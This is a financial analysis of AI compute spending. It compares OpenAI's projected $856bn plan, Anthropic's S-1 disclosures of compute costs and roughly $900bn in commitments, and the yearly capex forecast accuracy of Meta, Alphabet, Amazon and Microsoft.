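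OpenAI also can't be planning to follow the path in the table, which leads to $366bn of compute spending in 2030. That is more than the $350bn of revenue it projects for that year, and the company has told investors that it aims to be profitable by then. To spend $856bn in total and still be profitable in 2030, it would have to spend more in the earlier years. For example, it could spend $50bn, $110bn, $175bn, $240bn and $280bn in the years from 2026 to 2030. Spending would then grow by 120% in 2027 but by only 17% in 2030.

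December's forecasts fit this steeper start. Revenue of $105bn and cash burn of $40bn imply total spending of $145bn in 2027, and 77% of that is $111bn. The 65% average understates how much OpenAI's compute spending has to rise in the early years, so the 2027 figure will be a much better test of the plan than the average suggests. If that figure is nearer $80bn than $110bn, OpenAI will probably have to abandon either the $856bn total or its aim of making a profit in 2030.

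At the end of 2025, OpenAI was spending about $21.5bn a year on 1.9 gigawatts, or roughly $11bn per gigawatt. At that price, renting 30 gigawatts would cost about $340bn a year. OpenAI would be spending at about that rate in 2030 on the constant-growth path to $856bn, but at a far lower rate on the path to $600bn. So the July plan may not be much smaller in gigawatts than the $1.4tn plan Altman announced, though this conversion relies on a single year's prices.

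### Whether revenue could pay for it

The July presentation shows revenue rising from $36bn in 2026 to $350bn in 2030, an average growth rate of 77% a year. Constant growth at that rate would bring in about $760bn over the five years. OpenAI projects a total of $840bn, so its revenue also has to grow fastest early on.

OpenAI has a better record of meeting its revenue forecasts than its burn forecasts. It beat both known revenue forecasts for 2025, and the $35bn it expects for 2026 is about 17% above the forecast from early in the year, though slightly below July's $36bn. Revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025 and should grow about 2.7-fold in 2026. OpenAI now expects it to triple to $105bn in 2027, which would mean that growth speeds up again on a much larger base. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that the company expects $13bn in the fourth quarter of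 2026. To reach $105bn for 2027, revenue would then have to grow by about 30% in every quarter of that year, the same rate OpenAI expects between the third and fourth quarters of 2026.

OpenAI's growth is harder to judge because reports of its annualised revenue in autumn 2026 conflict. In October the company put it at about $50bn, but a figure of $70bn had circulated a few weeks earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that OpenAI itself had given investors the higher figure. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, cites a Financial Times account that investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to match the way Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. The fourth-quarter forecast of $13bn, or $52bn at a yearly rate, fits the lower figure, which is therefore the better one to compare with OpenAI's own projections.

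Costs would also have to fall sharply relative to revenue. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company's adjusted operating margin was −150% in the second quarter of 2026 and −109% in the third, which means its costs fell from $2.50 to $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Even after that quick fall, costs were well above the July plan's average of $1.33 over five years that include 2026. The adjusted figures also make OpenAI's losses look smaller by excluding share-based pay. They imply an operating loss of $10.9bn for the third quarter, while Dina gives $13.5bn with share-based pay included.

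The July figures are consistent with each other. Revenue of $840bn, minus $856bn for compute and infrastructure and $262bn for everything else, leaves a deficit of $278bn. OpenAI's projected burn fell while its compute spending rose, and higher projected revenue is a simpler explanation for this than Stan's suggestion that partners finance much of the construction. Partners do finance much of it, but the calculation above already counts the whole $856bn as OpenAI's spending, so whatever they finance must be in addition to that amount.

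If revenue came in 10% below plan and spending stayed the same, the deficit would grow by $84bn, or 30%. OpenAI could offset some of that by spending less on inference, since it would have fewer customers to serve, but it would still have to pay for any capacity it rents on take-or-pay terms.

### Where the rest of the money would come from

OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly $40bn in cash and cash equivalents, according to The Decoder, and raised $122bn in March 2026. Together these cover $162bn of the $278bn, so OpenAI would still need to find $116bn by 2030 even if it spent all its cash. The leaked accounts suggest that it started with less, perhaps $25bn in cash, which would raise the gap to about $130bn. In OpenAI's July model, the March money could run out in 2028, which is consistent with a shortfall before 2030.

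OpenAI faces no immediate crisis, since it still had more than $100bn at the end of September 2026 and expects to burn $40bn in 2027. But investors have become harder to persuade. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) reports that the company cut the target for its current funding round from $30bn to $20bn and lowered the valuation it was asking for from at least $1.4tn to about $1.25tn. By early December it had reportedly raised about $15bn and given investors more time. The full $20bn would close about a sixth of the gap. Borrowing is expensive because OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies.

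Much of the earlier money came from companies that sell OpenAI its computing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* describes the February announcement of $50bn from Amazon, $30bn from Nvidia and $30bn from SoftBank, with $35bn of Amazon's share subject to conditions. In the same deals, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100bn with Amazon's cloud business over eight years and to use five gigawatts of Nvidia's next chips. A supplier that gets its investment back as sales has reasons to invest that an ordinary shareholder doesn't, so the size of the round is weaker evidence that the plan makes financial sense than the same sum from outsiders would be. Still, suppliers have been willing to help pay for the plan, and OpenAI may need them to do so again before 2028.

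### Too much compute, or too little

When OpenAI raised its total to $750bn in July, Hess noted that some people worried it was overinvesting. But 鲍 and 张 relay a New York Times report of 9 September in which an unnamed person familiar with the figures said the company still felt very short of compute. The expensive last-minute purchases of 2025 support this, as does a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that supply was meeting only about 70% of demand. Most of the six gigawatts that OpenAI has contracted from Oracle is still under development.

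Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different years. OpenAI can be short of chips in 2026 and still have committed to more computing capacity than it can afford in 2029. The current shortage is good evidence that OpenAI will use the capacity it gets next year, but it is poor evidence that customers will pay for several times as much by the end of the decade.

The harm from overbuying would depend on how much OpenAI has already contracted to buy. IT之家's *OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* reports that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, calculated this from contracts that OpenAI and its suppliers have disclosed. The main contracts are about $300bn with Oracle, $250bn with Microsoft and $138bn with Amazon, plus up to $22.4bn with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Most run for five to eight years, and charges build up as each batch of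 capacity comes into service.

Moerdler estimates that OpenAI will spend $614bn through 2030 if every contract goes to plan, with yearly spending peaking at $184bn in 2031. Delays, cancellations and changes to hardware orders could lower or postpone that spending. His total is very close to OpenAI's February projection, but about $240bn less than the $856bn in the July presentation. OpenAI may have signed undisclosed contracts for part of that $240bn, and it can still drop the rest without breaking a contract.

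## Anthropic's prospectus: signed commitments beside audited costs

Outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's commitments and past spending. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published both for itself in one document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. A company must file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The company is legally liable for material misstatements in it, so the filing is better evidence than a presentation to investors.

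The table of contractual obligations was blank in the October version, as it had been in the first confidential draft and five later ones, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November, in the first of three amendments, and raised the total slightly on 10 November. The last amendment, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 17 November, two days before the shares began trading.

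### Past costs

| Period | Compute and infrastructure cost | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute | Audited period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33bn | $1.16bn | $0.50 | No |
| All of 2025 | $7.3bn | $4.6bn | $0.63 | Yes |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95bn | $16.29bn | $1.82 | No |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9bn | $16.96bn | $1.71 | No |

The half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the third-quarter cost comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). US rules require an auditor's report on the annual accounts in a prospectus but not on interim figures. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) confirms that the interim statements to 30 September are unaudited.

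The $7.3bn for 2025 has the weakest source, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026), which is a hostile commentary on leaked drafts of the prospectus. The number does fit the other figures. The cost in the third quarter of 2026 was up 382% on a year earlier, so the cost in the same quarter of 2025 was about $2.1bn. Subtracting that and the first-half cost from $7.3bn leaves $2.9bn for the last quarter of 2025. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) gives $5.6bn for the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly costs from the third quarter of 2025 are therefore $2.1bn, $2.9bn, $3.3bn, $5.6bn and $9.9bn, with no odd jump or dip. But compute costs are spread across several lines of Anthropic's accounts, so the $7.3bn may not itself have been audited, even though the 2025 accounts were.

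Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. About half of the quarter's cost, $5.0bn, went on short-term compute, which according to the company costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suspects that temporary discounts from one supplier, SpaceX, had also run out. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.71, and an operating profit of $974m turned into a loss of $567m. (A $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching donations contributed to the loss.)

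Scaled up to a year, compute cost is $17.9bn based on the first half of 2026 and $39.6bn based on the third quarter. Using the third quarter as the baseline instead of the first half therefore more than halves any ratio of commitments to past cost.

Anthropic's net loss is not a useful baseline. The company lost $104bn in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3bn of that was a non-cash charge, which arose mainly because its rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) more valuable to their holders.

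### Four totals for future commitments

Reporters published several totals within about six weeks, and the highest is 74% above the lowest.

| Total | Date | What it counts | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $518bn | 29 September | Expected infrastructure spending, from a confidential draft | A decade |
| $542–567bn | 26 October | $417bn of agreements, plus $125–150bn of reserved capacity | Agreements of 1 to 20 years; reserved capacity from 2028–2031 |
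| $782–807bn | 26 October onwards | Nine arrangements described in the filing | 2026–2036 |
| $900.9bn | 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases with a stated value | To 2045 |

Reuters reported the $518bn. About 80% of it, or roughly $414bn, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). In mid-October The Wall Street Journal saw a newer draft, with a total above $600bn and talks under way on another $150bn.

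The $542–567bn range comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. UA.News, which relays the breakdown, dates the $417bn of agreements to the end of 2025. That date is hard to believe because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55bn then, and it signed its large SpaceX contracts from May 2026 onwards.

MarketWatch and The New York Times both calculated a maximum of $807bn, and Tom's Hardware got $782–807bn by adding up the deals in the filing. This range includes the same $125–150bn of reserved capacity as Forlini's, so the $240bn gap between the two estimates comes entirely from the signed agreements. Leases of chips from Broadcom, worth $161.2bn, would explain about two-thirds of the gap if Forlini's total leaves them out.

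The $900.9bn is Anthropic's own figure and replaces the $895.4bn it gave on 2 November. It covers contracts signed before and after 30 September but leaves out two arrangements that have no fixed price, so it is not the $807bn plus later deals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) identifies the two as the $125–150bn of reserved capacity on Google's chips and more than $20bn of hardware from AMD. Anthropic puts their combined value at $150–175bn. Adding that to the $900.9bn gives the widest possible total, about $1.05–1.08tn.

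Without those two arrangements, the deals that Tom's Hardware lists come to $637bn, or $644bn after an increase in the Google contract that Anthropic disclosed in November. The remaining $257bn or so of the $900.9bn must come from contracts that the earlier tallies missed. None of the listed deals runs past 2036, while the full total runs to 2045, so much of the $257bn is probably long leases on data centres. Anthropic has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, to lease capacity at sites where partners provide the land and power and handle day-to-day operation.

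Anthropic has also been signing contracts very quickly, so differences in definition explain only part of the rise since September. Its purchase commitments rose from $55bn at the end of 2025 to $265.6bn at the end of June 2026 and $313.8bn at the end of September. The September figure is included in the obligations table, which totals $320bn. The other $575bn or so of the $895.4bn is outside the table, presumably because it consists of leases that had not yet begun and deals signed in October.

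### Which contracts Anthropic could leave

An early draft of the obligations table had a column for "non-cancelable purchase commitments". The public version has only "purchase commitments", so some of the total may not be binding. The terms of the individual contracts, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, are a better guide to what is binding. The table below uses those terms, with the newer figure for Google.

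| Terms | Contracts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay, unless the supplier commits a serious breach | Google $121.3bn, Amazon $110bn, Microsoft $44.9bn | $276bn |
| Five-year equipment leases, with no exit except on default | Broadcom | $161bn |
| Dependent on the supplier delivering | Nscale $44.6bn, Lambda $41.3bn | $86bn |
| Open to cancellation at 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn |
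| No fixed sum, so outside the $900.9bn | Google-chip suppliers, AMD | $150–175bn |

Nscale and Lambda rent out data-centre capacity. Their contracts are conditional, but Anthropic does not control the condition. If Nscale delivers working chips on time, Anthropic has to pay for them. Only the SpaceXAI contracts let Anthropic leave if demand falls. The Indian Express (2026) points out that either party can give notice, so Anthropic could also lose this capacity when it wants to keep it.

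SpaceXAI will charge Anthropic about $3.1bn a month once delivery is complete, which the companies expect in December 2026. That is $37bn a year, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at the third-quarter rate. Of Anthropic's contracts, this one adds the most to the bill in the short term and is also the easiest to exit.

### Yearly commitments against yearly cost

The $900.9bn in commitments covers 19 years and the annualised first-half cost of $17.9bn covers one, so the ratio of 50 between them is meaningless. A fair comparison depends on when the money falls due. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7bn falls due in the twelve months from 1 October 2026, a total of $451.6bn by the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

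Spread over the four and a quarter years from October 2026 to December 2030, $451.6bn is about $106bn a year, or six times the annualised first-half cost. The multiple is lower with a more recent baseline, and lower still excluding the money that Anthropic might not have to pay.

| Commitments counted | Per year | Multiple of first-half rate ($17.9bn) | Multiple of third-quarter rate ($39.6bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
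| Everything due by the end of 2030 | $106bn | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| The same, without SpaceXAI | $78bn | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Due in the year to September 2027 | $71bn | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft only | $67bn | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft only | $34bn | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The row without SpaceXAI subtracts the full $120.5bn, which is slightly too much because Anthropic can't leave before spring 2027 and will owe several months of charges by then. The subtraction also assumes that the $900.9bn includes the whole contract. The last two rows spread each contract evenly over its term, although the real payments start low and rise as capacity arrives. They also omit the $257bn of contracts that nobody has itemised, so they show only the firm part of the itemised contracts. Tom's Hardware used the same method for the five largest contracts, including SpaceXAI at its full monthly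 rate, and got $103bn a year. This is close to $106bn only by coincidence, because the two figures cover different contracts and periods.

Depending on which contracts count, Anthropic's yearly commitments range from slightly below its compute bill at the third-quarter rate to 2.7 times that bill. The multiple of six holds only against the older first-half rate. For the near future, the best comparison is probably the $70.7bn against the third-quarter rate, because the company dated the payments itself and the baseline is the most recent. On that comparison, Anthropic has committed to about 1.8 times what it now spends on compute. Actual spending should be higher, because the company expects to rent additional short-term compute. The comparison is also imperfect because payments and the matching costs can fall in different years.

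Anthropic's committed compute spending rises fastest in the first year. Its compute cost about $21.8bn in the year to September 2026, and its commitments for the following year are $70.7bn, so the cost will at least triple. After that, it needs to grow only about 25% a year to reach $451.6bn by the end of 2030. The first jump is believable because Anthropic's compute cost grew nearly fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The later growth looks slow mainly because the company hasn't yet signed for everything it will want in 2029 and 2030. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects it to need more compute than it has contracted.

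### Whether revenue can carry the commitments

Anthropic explains the gap between its commitments and its past costs by saying that it buys most capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A company that buys this early and grows this fast will have orders much larger than its previous year's costs.

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $1.38bn, or $5.5bn at a yearly rate. Over the next twelve months its compute cost about $21.8bn, nearly four times that rate. Revenue over those twelve months was about $35bn, although anyone who had foreseen the compute bill would have had good reason to doubt that the company could pay it. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue ran at $67.8bn a year, and the compute commitments for the next twelve months are $70.7bn. Anthropic's coming compute costs are therefore much smaller relative to its revenue than they were a year earlier, even allowing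 for the short-term compute it will add.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic's purchase commitments were about $55bn at the time, and his statement doesn't show that the company applied the same caution to the hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments it signed in 2026.

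Kahn (2026) gives the opposing reading in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, arguing that Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whatever happens, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8bn of future services, while Anthropic had minimum purchase commitments of $265.6bn, about 25 times as much.

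Kahn is right about the contracts, but so far customers have used their freedom to buy more. By September 2026, the average customer group from a year earlier was spending about nine times as much. Anthropic also depends less on a few buyers, with its five largest accounts bringing in about 21% of revenue in the third quarter, down from 36% in the first. But growth is slowing. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, a slowdown central to Nolan's (2026) account of the amended filing, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Digitec calculates that another four quarters of 47% growth would bring in about $200bn, but doesn't expect that rate to last.

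Anthropic could survive the next year even if its growth stopped completely. Its operating costs other than compute, excluding the donation charge, were about $5.6bn in the third quarter, or $22bn a year. Together, those costs and the $70.7bn would exceed revenue of $67.8bn by about $25bn, or by $45bn if the company also kept renting $5bn of short-term compute each quarter. The $131.8bn it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover either shortfall.

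The share sale then added a great deal to that. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 in its last amendment, and increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. The sale raised $81.3bn, and business partners including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought another $26bn of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's part of the $81.3bn at about $79.4bn before fees, because existing shareholders sold some of the shares. The underwriting banks could also buy another $12.2bn of shares, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

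Without that option, Anthropic would have about $237bn, which is more than three times the coming year's commitments and a little over half of everything due by the end of 2030. OpenAI, by comparison, would still have to raise more than $100bn to carry out its plan.

The danger therefore comes later, from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when Anthropic's existing commitments average $117bn a year. If its other costs stay at about a third of revenue, as in the third quarter, it needs average revenue of about $175bn a year, 2.6 times the current rate, to cover all its costs without drawing on its cash. That is a modest target for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but most of the contracts would still bind Anthropic if it fell short.

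Some of Anthropic's financing would also get more expensive in that case. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing up to $42bn of convertible notes to Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price. Broadcom has also promised to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic defaults on a separate $63bn chip-leasing deal.

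### What the accounts don't separate

Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware worked out limits for the first half of 2026 from the company's main cost lines. Anthropic's entire cost of revenue was $2.38bn, so serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the $8.95bn total. Free access to Claude accounted for at most $640m more. That leaves at least $5.93bn, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

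Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7bn, for compute spent on researching future models. That can't be right, because it exceeds the total spent on compute for all purposes. The figure is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

The $5.93bn can't be split any further, and internal use may be a substantial part of it. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint (2026). When an engineer uses Claude to write billing software, the computing cost counts towards the same total as the cost of a training run. Treating the $5.93bn as the cost of developing new models would therefore overstate that cost by an unknown amount. The filing also has no breakdown by type of chip or electrical capacity, so a checker can't repeat Epoch AI's physical check on OpenAI for Anthropic.

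Safety spending is even harder to find. Reporters describe lines for cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing, but none of their reports gives an amount for safety. It is probably spread across several lines. Compute for safety research would come under research and development, while systems that screen customers' requests for dangerous content could come under cost of revenue. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised to put more of the company's talent into checking that its systems are safe, but he named no sum. The prospectus therefore provides a good baseline for Anthropic's compute commitments but none for its safety promises, including its $1bn pledge for evaluations.

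## Yearly capital spending forecasts at Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft

OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little to show how well they forecast their own spending. Meta, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft have longer records. They regularly tell investors how much capital spending to expect, revise the figure during the year and then report the actual amount in audited accounts.

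### First forecasts and outturns

The table shows the error in each year's first forecast, which the companies give in January or February with the previous year's results. Where a company gave a range, the error is measured from the midpoint.

| | First forecast | Later forecasts | Outturn | Percentage error | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | $30–37bn | $35–40bn, $37–40bn, $38–40bn | $39.2bn | +17% | 0.16 |
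| Meta, 2025 | $60–65bn | $64–72bn, $66–72bn, $70–72bn | $72.2bn | +16% | 0.14 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $75bn | $85bn, $91–93bn | $91.4bn | +22% | 0.20 |
| Amazon, 2025 | About $105bn | About $118bn, $125bn | $128bn | +22% | 0.20 |

At the start of 2024, Alphabet and Amazon said only that capex would rise, so their forecasts for that year can't be scored. Amazon's first forecast for 2025 also needs interpreting. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the $26.3bn spent in the last quarter of 2024 was a reasonable guide to the quarterly rate for 2025, which makes $105bn for the year. Much of the press rounded this to $100bn, which gives an error of 28%.

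All four errors are positive, and Meta spent more than the top of its first forecast range in both years. The October forecasts were within about 2% of actual spending, but the companies had reported nine months of spending by then. Amazon's October 2025 forecast of $125bn left about $35bn for the final quarter. It spent about $38bn that quarter, around 9% more.

Microsoft isn't in the table because its fiscal year ends in June and it gave no full-year total for 2024 or 2025. Its capex was $88bn in fiscal 2025, and Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts fiscal 2026 at more than $145bn. Its quarterly figures for calendar 2025 add up to about $118bn. Its April forecast of $190bn for calendar 2026 is 61% above the calendar 2025 figure but 115% above the fiscal 2025 one, so a checker who compares the forecast with the fiscal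 year gets nearly double the growth.

Microsoft's one testable full-year forecast came in July 2025, when it said that capex would grow more slowly in fiscal 2026 than the 58% it grew in fiscal 2025. It reversed this forecast in October, and capex grew 65%. Growth below 58% would have kept spending under $140bn, so Microsoft spent at least 4% more than its July forecast implied.

### The forecasts for 2026

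| | First forecast | Later forecasts | Forecast in October | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn before October | $135–145bn | +12% |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | Around $190bn before July | $195–205bn | +11% |
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn in July | $220bn | +10% |
| Microsoft | $190bn (April) | $175bn after the lease change | $170bn | −3% from $175bn |

The October figures come from Meta (2026), *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (TheWrap, 2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) and *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). After first-quarter results, the press put the four companies' combined plans at about $725bn, the sum of the upper ends of their ranges. On the same basis, the October forecasts total $740bn, or $755bn if the leases that Microsoft reclassified in July are added back.

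Microsoft's last cut postponed spending, because some of the data-centre capacity it had arranged to rent arrived late. One month into the July-to-September quarter, it forecast more than $50bn of capex for the quarter, but it spent $45.2bn, about 10% less.

The year's results will probably be above some of these forecasts and below others. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet needs to spend $63–73bn in the fourth quarter to reach its current forecast range, after spending $51.4bn in the third. If its quarterly spending stayed flat, it would finish the year at about $183bn, well below the current range but close to the middle of February's.

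Amazon is more likely to exceed its forecast. Its operating cash flow was $168.3bn in the twelve months to September 2026 and its free cash flow was −$42.4bn (Amazon, 2026), so it spent $210.7bn on property and equipment. To match the $220bn forecast for 2026 that it repeated in October, it would need to spend roughly $48bn in the fourth quarter, about $9bn more than a year earlier. It spent $75.9bn in the third quarter. Spending the same amount in the fourth would bring the year's total to about $248bn, 13% above the October forecast and 24% above the one from February.

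### Bias and scatter

The *bias* of a set of forecast errors is their average, and the *scatter* is how far individual errors vary around that average. The four log ratios for 2024 and 2025 average 0.17, meaning the companies typically spent 19% more than they first forecast. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is only 0.03. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the scatter (dividing by four rather than three when calculating the scatter), and bias accounts for 98% of it here.

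A checker can correct for a stable bias but not for scatter. Multiplying the first forecasts for 2026 by 1.19 gives $149bn for Meta, $214bn for Alphabet and $238bn for Amazon. These corrected figures are 6% to 8% above the midpoints of the companies' October forecasts, while the uncorrected figures are 9% to 11% below them. So far the correction has helped, although it looks somewhat too large for Meta and Alphabet.

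But four errors are a small sample, and three of them come from the same year, when the companies were all responding to the same surge in demand for AI and buying from many of the same suppliers. Meta's earlier errors, made in other conditions, were less consistent. It forecast $29–34bn for 2022 and spent $32.0bn, an error of about 2%. In February 2023, while it was cutting costs, it forecast $30–33bn for the year and spent $28.1bn, an error of −11%. From 2022 to 2025, Meta's average log ratio was 0.05 and the standard deviation was 0.13, more than twice the average. The AI boom therefore explains the steady underestimates since 2024 better than a permanent habit of forecasting too low does.

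Some of the overspending reflects higher prices rather than bigger plans. Jassy said memory chip costs were the main reason Amazon raised its 2026 forecast by $20bn (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In April, Microsoft attributed about $25bn of its $190bn forecast to higher component prices.

Companies may also have a reason to make their first forecast low. Meta's shares fell about 7% the day after it raised the bottom of its range in October 2026. Microsoft's rose 9% in July, when investors were probably relieved that it had not increased its spending plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). A finance chief who expects such reactions might prefer to start with a cautious figure and raise it when the company can also report good revenue growth. But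 both companies published other news on the same days, so the share price changes may have had other causes, and the forecasts don't show whether companies started low on purpose or were surprised by how fast demand grew.

### Why this record is better than the private developers'

Each forecast covers a single year, and much of that year's spending is already settled when the company makes the forecast, because data centres take more than a year to build and companies order chips months ahead. OpenAI's projections, by contrast, run to 2030 and include years for which it has not yet chosen all its suppliers.

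The companies also normally use the same definition of capital spending in their forecasts and their reported figures. Meta, for example, includes principal payments on finance leases in both, so a checker doesn't have to guess what "spent" means, as they would with OpenAI's $8bn for 2025. Microsoft's lease change broke this pattern in July 2026, but the company restated its forecast, so a checker can adjust for the change.

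Legal liability protects the outturns more than the forecasts. A listed company that misreports its capex can face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission and lawsuits from shareholders, and an auditor checks the annual figure. For forecasts, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields companies from most private lawsuits if they attach meaningful warnings, such as the one Microsoft read out at the start of its July 2025 call. A forecast that turns out to be wrong is therefore rarely a legal problem, though one that executives knew to be false could be. (The Act's protection doesn't extend to initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the forecasts in its prospectus.)

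Managers also have considerable control over the result, though Microsoft's late data centres show that this control has limits. A company can postpone orders if it is running above its forecast in September, or bring them forward if it is running below. This makes capex easier to forecast than revenue, which depends on customers. An accurate forecast therefore shows that a company can keep to a budget, not that it can predict how much computing it will need.

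The forecasts have been much steadier than OpenAI's. During 2026 Meta, Alphabet and Amazon each raised their forecasts by 10% to 12%, while OpenAI's expected spending for the year rose by 45%. OpenAI is growing much faster, so some of that difference would exist even if it forecast equally well.

### What the capex figures include

Each company's capex figures are consistent over time, but the four companies' figures are not directly comparable because they treat finance leases differently. If each company signed a finance lease on a data centre valued at $10bn and repaid the principal evenly over 20 years, Microsoft would add the full $10bn to its capex in the quarter when the lease began, Meta would add $500m a year, and Alphabet and Amazon would add nothing. Alphabet's and Amazon's headline figures count only purchases of property and equipment, and Amazon also deducts incentives and the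 proceeds of sales. If Microsoft counted only purchases of property and equipment, its $45.2bn for July to September 2026 would be $39bn, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

These differences have little effect on the percentage errors, because each company measures its forecast and actual spending the same way. But they affect any total for the four companies, including the $725bn.

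The figures also cover much more than AI. Amazon's $220bn includes robots and satellites. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex from April to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which Microsoft said customers were using for both AI and other work. It also said that customers other than the leading AI developers brought in nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the fiscal year. None of the four companies reports how much of its capex is for AI, so their record shows only how well they forecast total capital spending. A large error in a company's AI spending forecast would not show in these figures if other spending offset it.

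### From one year to five

None of the four companies publishes a five-year capital spending forecast. In October 2026, Meta was still working on its 2027 budget, and Alphabet and Amazon said only that their spending would increase significantly in 2027. The nearest thing to a long-term figure is the $1.08tn of commitments, some running past 2031, in an Alphabet filing described in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet could spend far more than that total, which is the amount it has agreed to pay.

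The annual forecasts still allow a rough test. Meta spent $28.1bn in 2023, and the midpoint of its first forecast for 2024 was $33.5bn, a rise of 19%. Someone could have turned that forecast into a three-year plan by assuming the same growth each year.

| | Plan at 19% growth | Actual or latest forecast | Percentage error | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $33.5bn | $39.2bn | +17% | 0.16 |
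| 2025 | $39.9bn | $72.2bn | +81% | 0.59 |
| 2026 | $47.6bn | About $140bn | +194% | 1.08 |

By the third year, the log error is nearly seven times as large as in the first. Meta never published such a plan, and its internal projections may have been better. But the example shows that a company's annual forecasts can each be off by only 16% or 17% while a plan built on the first of them is off by a factor of three. Each January, the company bases its new forecast on what it spent the year before, which removes the accumulated error, but a five-year plan keeps that error until the company revises it.

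Forecast errors build up faster when they run in the same direction. If a company underestimated its growth by a log ratio of 0.17 every year, its spending in the fifth year would be about 2.4 times the plan. If its errors had no bias and varied independently with Meta's longer-run standard deviation of 0.13, the typical error in the fifth year would be 0.13 × √5, or 0.29, which is a miss of about a third. The four companies' records are too short to show which case is more realistic, and they come from businesses that were already large and profitable.

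The four companies' record with yearly forecasts is a reasonable guide to how accurate a private developer's budget for the coming year will be. If OpenAI or Anthropic gave a compute budget for 2027, an error of 20% would be ordinary even for a well-established company. The record is of very little use for judging a total for 2030.

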